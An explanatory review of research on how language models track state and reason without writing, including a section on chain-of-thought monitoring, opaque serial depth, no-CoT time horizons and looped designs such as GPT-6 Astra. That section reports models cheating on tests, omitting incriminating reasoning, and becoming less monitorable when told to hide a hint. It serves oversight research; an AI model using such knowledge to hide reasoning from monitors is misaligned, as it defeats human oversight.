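The 60 core items had three, five or seven changes, and the models got 31.7% of them right. On separate questions with a single change, they got 84.9% right. When the researchers gave the models the core items again, with 512 tokens and a request to think step by step, accuracy rose to 88.0%.

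Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right. At 100 changes, 326 of the 360 answers were a single wrong number, so most of the failures were not formatting problems.

### What a low score can mean

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 core items right, fewer than a model with 350 million parameters. It hit the 16-token limit on every one of them. To separate the effects of the limit and the instructions, Hou and colleagues ran the core items in four ways. Here are the correct answers out of 60 for four of the models:

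| Version | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | All 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, 16 tokens | 0 | 14 | 31 | 56 | 31.7% |
| Reworded instructions, 16 tokens | 11 | 52 | 39 | 57 | 39.8% |
| Core instructions, 512 tokens, last number counts | 60 | 60 | 35 | 56 | 50.9% |
| Written steps, 512 tokens, last number counts | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 88.0% |

When Sonnet was allowed a longer answer, it got everything right, evidently by ignoring the instruction to give only the final number and writing out its working. Its score of zero therefore reflects a failure to follow instructions and is not evidence of how many changes it can combine without writing. On a similar set of 30 items with the same 16-token limit, Sonnet scored 0 with the original wording and 27 with a casual one. Rewording the instructions also raised Opus 4.5's score from 14 to 52 without any extra room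 to write.

The average over all 18 models obscures the fact that truncation mostly affected four of them. Opus, Sonnet, Falcon3 3B and Qwen3 4B produced 199 of the 217 truncated core answers. They also account for 191 of the 195 correct answers that the models gained from the larger limit when only the last number counted. Written steps raised the accuracy of the other 14 models from 39% to 85%. The larger limit hardly helped these models, so the difference between their two conditions is a real effect of writing out the steps.

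Even so, a score from this test doesn't measure a fixed capacity. Each model answered four sets of 15 core items generated by the same program, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points between sets. Accuracy also depends on how the problem is presented. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that small models were almost perfect on constant values when the problem looked like an existing long-context test, but near chance when the same sequence appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells.

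### Why the depth limit does not explain the errors

Leo's final score is his starting score plus his gains minus his losses, and the order of the changes doesn't matter. Circuits of fixed depth can compute such sums (the problem is in TC0), so the theoretical limit on tracking shuffles of five objects doesn't apply. Even if it did, three to seven changes would be too few for it to matter.

To answer in one pass, a model has to find the changes that involve Leo, give each one the right sign and add them up. Some errors seem to arise before the model combines any changes. When only one change in the list involved the person in question, the models got 52.4% right, compared with 84.9% on the single-change questions. Truncation probably explains part of this gap, since it affected a fifth of all core answers. Accuracy fell to 32.2% with two relevant changes and 18.2% with four or more.

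A control task helps show what goes wrong. Hou and colleagues wrote longer lists with twelve people, then made a second version in which every relevant change went to someone else, so the correct answers were the starting scores. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 right in the second version but only 4 of 60 in the first, so it could find a person's score among distracting changes but could not apply the changes correctly. Many smaller models failed at both. When nine of them had to report one person's unchanged score, 86 of their 95 single-number answers were wrong, presumably because they mixed in other people's changes.

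The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also have trouble keeping running totals over long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models did well when values stayed constant or new values replaced old ones. Their performance on running totals and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

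These tasks differ in how many updates can affect the answer. If each new value replaces the last, only the final update to a variable matters, but in a running total, a mistake on any update makes the answer wrong. The researchers call this property sensitivity, and they found that models did worse on more sensitive sequences in the swap task. This could matter in practice because many of the real Python functions they examined were also highly sensitive.

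### The correlation with tool use

Hou and colleagues compared their scores with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software functions, including in multi-step tasks. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between the core score and the overall leaderboard score, τ was 0.45, meaning the two tests ranked roughly 72% of pairs in the same order. With only 18 models, the 95% interval for τ ran from 0.04 to 0.84.

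Single-step arithmetic, which involves no tracking, had a higher correlation with the leaderboard, at 0.72. The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant, was affected by truncated answers, and nearly disappeared without the Anthropic models. So the state-tracking correlation is not evidence that tracking in particular helps with tool use. Better models may simply do better on all of these tests, as they do on most benchmarks. Hou and colleagues advise against using the core score as a substitute for testing tool use.

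### Two algorithms for shuffles

A model's correct answers don't show how it reached them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this with small language models they fine-tuned to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles.

The simplest method would be to apply the shuffles one at a time. Each step would need the result of the one before, so by layer 6 the model could have applied only about six shuffles. A model could instead combine neighbouring shuffles in a tree, as in the earlier example where eight swaps took three rounds. Each layer would then double the number of shuffles combined, which could reach 64 by layer 6.

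Linear probes showed this doubling. Li and colleagues also changed the first shuffle in a list and copied internal vectors from the original run into the altered one. The number of positions they had to copy to restore the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected for a tree. They found no evidence that any model applied the shuffles one by one.

Some models first used a shortcut, computing the parity of the final arrangement, which is whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Parity depends only on how many odd shuffles are in the list, so attention can compute it without following their order. In the earlier example with eight swaps, the result had to be even, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements. These models then used a tree-like calculation to choose among the rest.

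Transformers often fail to learn parity, but these models, like those of He and colleagues, had the advantage of being trained on the correct result at every position.

Models that used only the tree usually did better on longer lists. Models that started with parity could still get parity right on lists too long for them to get the arrangement right. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and pretraining, and sometimes only on the order of the training data.

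Neither method keeps a running state in the human sense. In the tree, the model reaches the correct arrangement at position 8 by combining shuffles 1 to 4 with shuffles 5 to 8, not by applying shuffle 8 to the arrangement after shuffle 7.

These models had also trained intensively on a single task. Li and colleagues caution that their measurements are consistent with the two algorithms but do not prove that the models use exactly these. They also leave open whether models handle ordinary text in the same way.

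### Finding out what is in a box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied pretrained models on prompts closer to ordinary text. The prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

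If the model kept track of what was in every box as it read, a probe at the end of the text should be able to find any object's location. In CodeLlama 13B, probes located the mentioned objects less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). The first task is harder because it has eight possible answers, but the gap is still large.

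Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers all the relevant information in parallel at the last token before the answer. If it instead applied the instructions one after another in successive layers once it reached the question, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to find in earlier layers, but they weren't.

This method has a weakness when the model has to remove something. The models attached a kind of "removed" tag to the object and not to the combination of object and box. The standard test can't reveal this, because each object appears in only one box, so an object removed from its box is gone altogether. Tang and colleagues wrote three new types of problem where the shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone:

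| Problem | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

Someone who pictured the boxes would probably not forget the hat in Box 3 because of an instruction about Box 0. The researchers confirmed the explanation by erasing the tag inside the model. In CodeLlama, this restored the object in 66% of the failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. Llama 3.1 70B rarely made that mistake, so the larger model must handle the order better.

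Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from Li and colleagues' because their own instructions name each object. A model can therefore search for "watch" or "Box 1" when needed, whereas a shuffle such as 21345 specifies only which positions change.

### Keeping a state or working it out again

The human concept of working memory assumes that people hold the current state and change it with each update. A system that works out the state from the full list of updates only when asked can give the same answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these two processes.

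*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) found that small recurrent networks and transformers solved the same counting task in different ways. Each network received a number of items, then a signal, and then had to produce the same number of responses. The recurrent networks kept a running count. For three items, it rose to 3, then fell by 1 with each response, and the network stopped at 0. The two-layer transformers recomputed the count from the whole sequence at every step instead of storing it. They added 1 for each item, subtracted 1 for each response, and stopped when the sum was 0.

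Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer with too few attention layers must recompute in this way, because each update to a running count would require at least one more layer.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied mental arithmetic in language models. They blocked most of the calculation at earlier tokens and let information reach the last token only through a few middle layers. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of problems, so the models could do nearly all the important computation at the last token.

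Researchers can easily mistake the output of a good decoder for a state inside the model. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to read objects' locations from Qwen2.5 7B after each sentence of a story. A linear probe was right 42% of the time. A more elaborate decoder, which followed people's movements and worked out who was holding each object, reached 98.1%. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when given only the input vectors for each sentence's words, before the model had processed them. The decoder was doing the tracking itself, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model tracks the objects.

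Having more objects and places to track seems to lower people's accuracy but not that of large models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave 48 people and a range of models short stories about objects that move between places. In the version where people wrote their own answers, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects and three places. It did not depend reliably on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level of difficulty.

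These models may have done well because they only had to say where an object ended up. A model can often do this by finding the last move that involved the object, without adding anything up. People might also do better if they could look back at the information. Hou and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which adults found chains of arithmetic much harder when the numbers came from a memorized list than when they were on the screen.

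### A running state in writing

Models keep a running state when they write one down. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a model's written reasoning as a state that the model reads back to continue a calculation. The text needs to contain only what the next step requires, not an explanation of how the model reached its results.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined how small transformers track state when trained to write the new state after every update. The tasks had 60 possible states, and one task used shuffles of five objects. At each step, the model combined the next update with the last state it had written. Different groups of neurons in its final layers responded to different states, and the same group responded when different lists of updates led to the same state.

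The researchers then replaced some of the written states with wrong ones. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, but when the last written state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7%. We would expect this from a model that relies on the last written state, because applying a shuffle to the wrong arrangement always gives a wrong result. A model that recomputed each state from the original list would have been unaffected.

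Training on examples with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6% when the last written state was wrong. Probes suggested that the model had learned to ignore the wrong state in the text and recover the correct one from its internal vectors, which was possible because attention could still access the earlier calculation. A transformer can therefore learn to use both a written state and an internal one, although these models did so only after training on examples with errors.

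*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) compares written reasoning steps with meaningless filler in a much larger model, DeepSeek V3. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate result became readable in its internal vectors just before the model wrote it. When dots replaced the reasoning, intermediate results appeared at the dots, but the pattern looked more like an ordinary single-pass calculation spread over several positions than a step-by-step derivation.

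Writing down the state did not make Zhang and colleagues' models reliable on longer lists. After training on lists of up to 20 updates, the models scored 98% on lists of 21, 53% on lists of 23 and 0% on lists of 30, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100%. The state was always in the text, but the models also had to find the next update in the original list. They may have failed at this step, which the LSTM avoids because it receives the updates one at a time.

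## Measuring unwritten reasoning for oversight

AI developers look for misbehavior partly by reading models' chains of thought, usually with a second model that flags anything suspicious. This only works if the reasoning that matters is in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning, because it has nowhere else to keep the intermediate results of a long calculation. How hard the task must be depends on how much the model can work out without writing, which researchers now try to measure.

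### The chain of thought as working memory

The harms that worry people most include a model sabotaging research over a long period. Korbak and colleagues think that most of these harms need careful planning, and that planning needs working memory, by which they mean a store of intermediate results that the model can reason about further.

Information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can do without writing anything down, even when the work is spread over many tokens. To complete a calculation with more sequential steps than that, the model must write some intermediate results in the text.

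Korbak and colleagues' use of "working memory" fits the broad definition, but a chain of thought is closer to a notepad than to the memory people use for mental arithmetic, because it can hold far more than four or seven items and people can read it.

The "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims. The first is that a transformer must write down part of its reasoning on sufficiently difficult tasks. This follows from the architecture if fixed-depth circuits are as limited as theorists believe. The second is that people can by default understand what the transformer writes, which depends on training. Models tend to use words as people do because they learn from human text, but heavy training on other goals could change that.

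Neither claim implies that the written reasoning is complete or truthful. A model planning a delivery route may have to write down the distances it has compared. But it can favor a route because the user seemed to like it without writing that down, since that preference takes no long calculation. Korbak and colleagues say that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning is elsewhere.

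Models also write down a lot of reasoning that they could do without writing. Monitors have caught models cheating on tests because the models openly wrote that they would, and it is unclear how often they needed to write it. Writing done out of habit could fade with training, but a model that needed to write would keep doing so until it could do the same work in its activations.

### Counting the longest hidden computation

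Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one human-readable step and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes the measure because counting layers is too vague. Model designs differ in what they call a layer, and an attention layer does much more than a simple layer.

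They count basic operations instead. Each operation takes one or two numbers. For example, it might add or multiply two numbers, or set a negative number to zero. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so the count is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the first round can add two pairs at once. Adding n numbers takes log₂(n) rounds, rounded up.

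Here is their example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Set negatives to zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Making the network wider adds little depth. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, each sum would take 10 rounds instead of 2, and the total would be 25. Depth grows much faster with the number of layers.

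The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Depth | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂(T) | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂(T) | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂(T) | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T) | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model. Many of the operations counted are rounds of addition inside large sums, and a single step of reasoning that a person would recognize may take hundreds of operations, so these figures are not numbers of reasoning steps. The figures are upper bounds because a shallower circuit could compute the same thing.

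### Designs that add depth

Other designs allow much longer hidden computations. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the model's vectors, and K the number of hidden reasoning steps:

| Design | What happens between readable steps | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state passes from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
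| Latent chain of thought | K forward passes feed vectors into one another | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of vectors | Earlier sessions feed into later ones | No fixed limit |

In COCONUT, an experimental method for latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector straight back into its first layer without choosing a word. If people can't read those vectors, 1,000 such steps form an unreadable computation 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass. For a model as deep as the smallest Gemma 3, the total depth would be about 4.5 million.

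A looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before producing each token, is a less extreme case. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, point out that 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. Looping is therefore no worse than adding layers if developers use few loops, but it makes large increases in depth easy. In one variant, the loops share their stored vectors. A late loop at one token can then feed an early loop at the next, so hidden work accumulates across tokens and depth grows with the length of the text.

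Some recurrent designs are shallower than the table suggests. Mamba normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but a shallow parallel calculation can produce the same result. For this reason, Merrill and colleagues called its state an illusion, and Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

### What counts as a readable step

All these figures depend on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or by looking at what training optimized the step for. They admit that both methods require judgment.

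Sheffield and colleagues adopt a specific version of the second approach. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only symbols that got their meaning from that training, so invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't count.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the symbols as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

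Training must also not pass error signals backward through the step, which COCONUT's training does. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. The definition of "readable" deliberately permits this so that developers can apply the rule to a planned model before they train it, when they can't yet know how clearly it will write. The drawback is that a model whose written reasoning has turned into gibberish gets the same depth as one that reasons in plain English.

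Under this rule, an agent that saves notes in text or exchanges text messages with other agents is no deeper than a single forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues also let each operation be any function of two 32-bit values. This and other changes lower their depth for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

Even a consistent method of measuring depth can give misleading results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each layer runs a long series of normalizing operations twice, which adds about 12,200 to the depth in total. Each series works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so almost no hidden reasoning can happen there. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

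DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, shows how much the choice of readable steps matters. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. From one revision to the next, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth with and without treating this information as readable:

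| Model | Depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, revisions readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, revisions not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

To find out which row is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed every token with a probability of 3% or less from each blend. Scores on math, coding and science tests stayed about the same, so the model doesn't need the discarded information for those tasks. At least 85% of the remaining tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text or close in meaning to them. In other tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

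This favors the lower figure for the current model. Sheffield and colleagues' rule still classifies the model as much deeper, regardless of test results, because the blends are not ordinary tokens. A stricter rule has some merit here, since Engels and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make such vectors harder to read.

Readable snapshots also may not show how the model got from one to the next. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss this step.

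### Timing tasks done without written steps

Depth limits what a model could compute, but doesn't show what it has learned to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and coauthors, measured this directly. The study gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks, including math, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

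The researchers then compared each model's success with the time a person would need. The no-CoT time horizon is the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. They found it by fitting a logistic curve, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model can solve some tasks longer than its horizon. For example, with a horizon of 3 minutes and an s of 0.55, it would solve 65% of one-minute tasks and 22% of half-hour tasks.

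GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Earlier work had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. Ward and colleagues attribute most progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

The human times are the weakest part of the method. Some benchmarks came with measured times and the researchers ran small trials for others, but for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, which they had given examples of human times. If all the estimates were double the true times, the horizons would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change. If the errors were worse for long tasks, the trend would also be wrong. Two checks make a large error in the trend less likely. The doubling time was roughly similar when the researchers used only questions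 with measured times, and when they measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that the reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve a question. On the token measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days.

The human times also assume that people have a calculator, paper and a pencil. A three-minute horizon therefore compares a model without notes to a person with them, so it doesn't mean the model has the working memory of someone thinking for three minutes. Ward and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on unwritten reasoning, since reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and might do better with practice.

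### GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues' trend predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have passed that already.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the test that month on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. This table gives the accuracy of both models on six benchmarks, and Astra's horizon on each:

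| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% | too easy to estimate |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |

The overall horizon is much less certain than these gains. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the uncertainty had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. They concluded that the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to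 40 minutes.

One reader objected, fairly, that the result depends on those invented zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, from math alone, gives the range some support. But GPT-5.5's 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. Accuracy on individual benchmarks is better evidence of a jump than the horizons are.

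Multi-hop questions, which require a model to find one fact to look up the next, show more directly how many steps Astra can do in sequence. One question from September asks the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Without written reasoning, Astra was right in all 20 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 6. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right 20% of the time.

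Someone who knew all the facts could answer even the longest version in a minute or two. Astra therefore fails at some tasks far shorter than its estimated horizon, probably because every step in them depends on the one before. Such differences between tasks are lost when the horizon is given as a single number of minutes.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that part of Astra is a looped transformer. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and using many more loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

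That statement is still consistent with a sizable increase. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought.

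### Why ability can grow faster than depth

Sheffield and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of scaling, the depth of standard transformers grows by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. The no-CoT horizon was already doubling every year before Astra. Several factors probably explain the difference.

Depth limits how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing, and models don't reach that limit. Many pretrained models have dozens of layers but fail to combine three changes to a score without writing out the steps. Better training can improve this without changing the architecture or its opaque serial depth. For example, researchers have trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought in one forward pass.

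A small increase in depth can also greatly increase how much a model can track. In He and colleagues' experiments with shuffles, each doubling of the number of layers let a model track nearly four times as many shuffles.

The time a person needs for a task measures the total work, not how much of it must happen in sequence. A person takes far longer to do a hundred separate sums than one, but a transformer can do them in parallel. More room for parallel work seems to help Astra. Adding filler (the numbers from 1 to 500) to the question raised its accuracy in competition math by 12 percentage points, although filler adds almost no sequential depth.

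Looping could especially help with multi-hop questions. In the earlier example about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may identify John Lennon only after the layers that could retrieve facts about him. A looped model can use those layers again. Two loops of 60 layers might therefore answer such questions better than 120 different layers, despite having the same depth. This is a plausible explanation of Astra's results, but testing it would require two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without.

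Finally, part of the growth may come from the horizon calculation. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Astra on the real short-answer benchmarks, s was about 0.28. At that value, improving from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length more than quadruples a model's horizon. At an s of 0.55, the same improvement doubles it.

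The lookup chains and multi-hop questions suggest that Astra can do more steps in sequence than earlier models, so parallel work and the steepness of the curve can't be the whole explanation. Overseers therefore can't rely on a promise to keep depth within a factor of two to limit unwritten reasoning to the same factor.

### What each measure is good for

N-back and span scores are of little use for this kind of oversight. A transformer can do n-back at any n with two layers, and repeating a list takes no long calculation, so a model with perfect scores on both may be able to do very little unwritten reasoning. Low scores don't show that a model has to write its reasoning down, since they often come from interference or a misunderstood instruction. A model that fails to keep an unwritten choice, such as the secret word in Hangman, may still be able to calculate without writing out the steps.

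The other measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it estimates | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| N-back and span | How well a model retrieves items from its context | After training |
| Opaque serial depth | How long a hidden computation the design allows | Before training |
| No-CoT time horizon | How much work a model can do without written steps | After training |
| Monitorability tests | How much a reader can learn about a model's behavior from its output | After training |

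Depth is most useful for assessing large changes in design. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, while a latent chain of thought could multiply a model's depth by a thousand. Depth is much less informative for comparing two models whose depths differ by a factor of two.

The no-CoT horizon is closer to what overseers want to know, but the result depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately. Extra training for the test could fix this, but it might also teach the model new abilities.

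A monitorability test is also needed to show that a model leaves more out of its chain of thought, because a longer horizon doesn't show this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, but the range of such tasks grows as the horizon lengthens.

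It is unclear whether Astra's looping contributed to the decline. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two small models. They gave the models hints and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged them. When the prompt asked a model with 1.4 billion parameters not to mention the hint, its monitorability score on logic questions fell from 78% with four loops to 42% with eight. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed roughly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

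To use any of these numbers as a safety limit, overseers would also need to know how much reasoning a harmful act takes. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes' worth of reasoning may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst harms to need extended reasoning, but leave open whether all do. Some harmful actions may take hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks, and no limit on unwritten reasoning would be low enough to rule those out.

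## Errors over long chains and long tasks

An n-back test usually has 24 letters, while a model working on a software project may take thousands of steps. An error rate too small to show up in 24 steps can ruin a run of thousands, so a test that short would provide little evidence of how the model would do on a long run, even if it measured exactly the right ability.

### The simplest model

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error spoils the result. A run of H steps then succeeds with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length at which a run succeeds with probability s:

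H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of no error in 24 steps | Steps at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 6,931 |

The models in the last two rows look almost the same on a 24-step test, but one can work ten times as long as the other.

In real runs, an error doesn't always spoil the result. If a model is 99% accurate per step and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it has an even chance of a correct result after about 693 steps instead of 69. Doing each step three times and taking the majority answer would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% and extend the run to about 2,300 steps at the same odds, if the three attempts fail independently. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used repetition like this to make basic arithmetic reliable while a model computed MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196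 tool calls that depended on one another. But majority voting helped only slightly on Sinha and colleagues' task, probably because a model's attempts tend to share mistakes.

Errors within a run are not independent either. *World Model Science* (2026) found that agents' errors cluster in time and come in cascades of limited size. (An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

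It is hard to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the work. This is the p^H formula with minutes in place of steps. In 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably falls as the task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't support this conclusion, because the short tasks and the long ones are different tasks. If half the tasks of each length carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%, an agent will succeed at 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, the second figure would be the square of the first, or about 39%. The risk therefore seems to fall with time, although it is constant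 within each task.

Zhao also gave two open reasoning models the same problems in two versions, one twice as long as the other. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps in the longer version. Much of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A step can therefore be harder in a long task than in a short one, which is another reason not to extrapolate from short tests.

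### Long problems with easy steps

*LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The questions are short and leading models can do each step on its own, but a solution takes many interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Both models are older than GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

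Small errors at each step could produce the low scores without a special limit on long reasoning. By the simple formula, a model that got 99.77% of steps right would solve about 10% of problems with 1,000 steps. The models also had to work out which steps to take, and they may have failed at that. *SokoBench* uses box-pushing puzzles simple enough that tracking the board should not be the main difficulty. On these puzzles, reasoning models planned worse when the solution took more than 25 moves.

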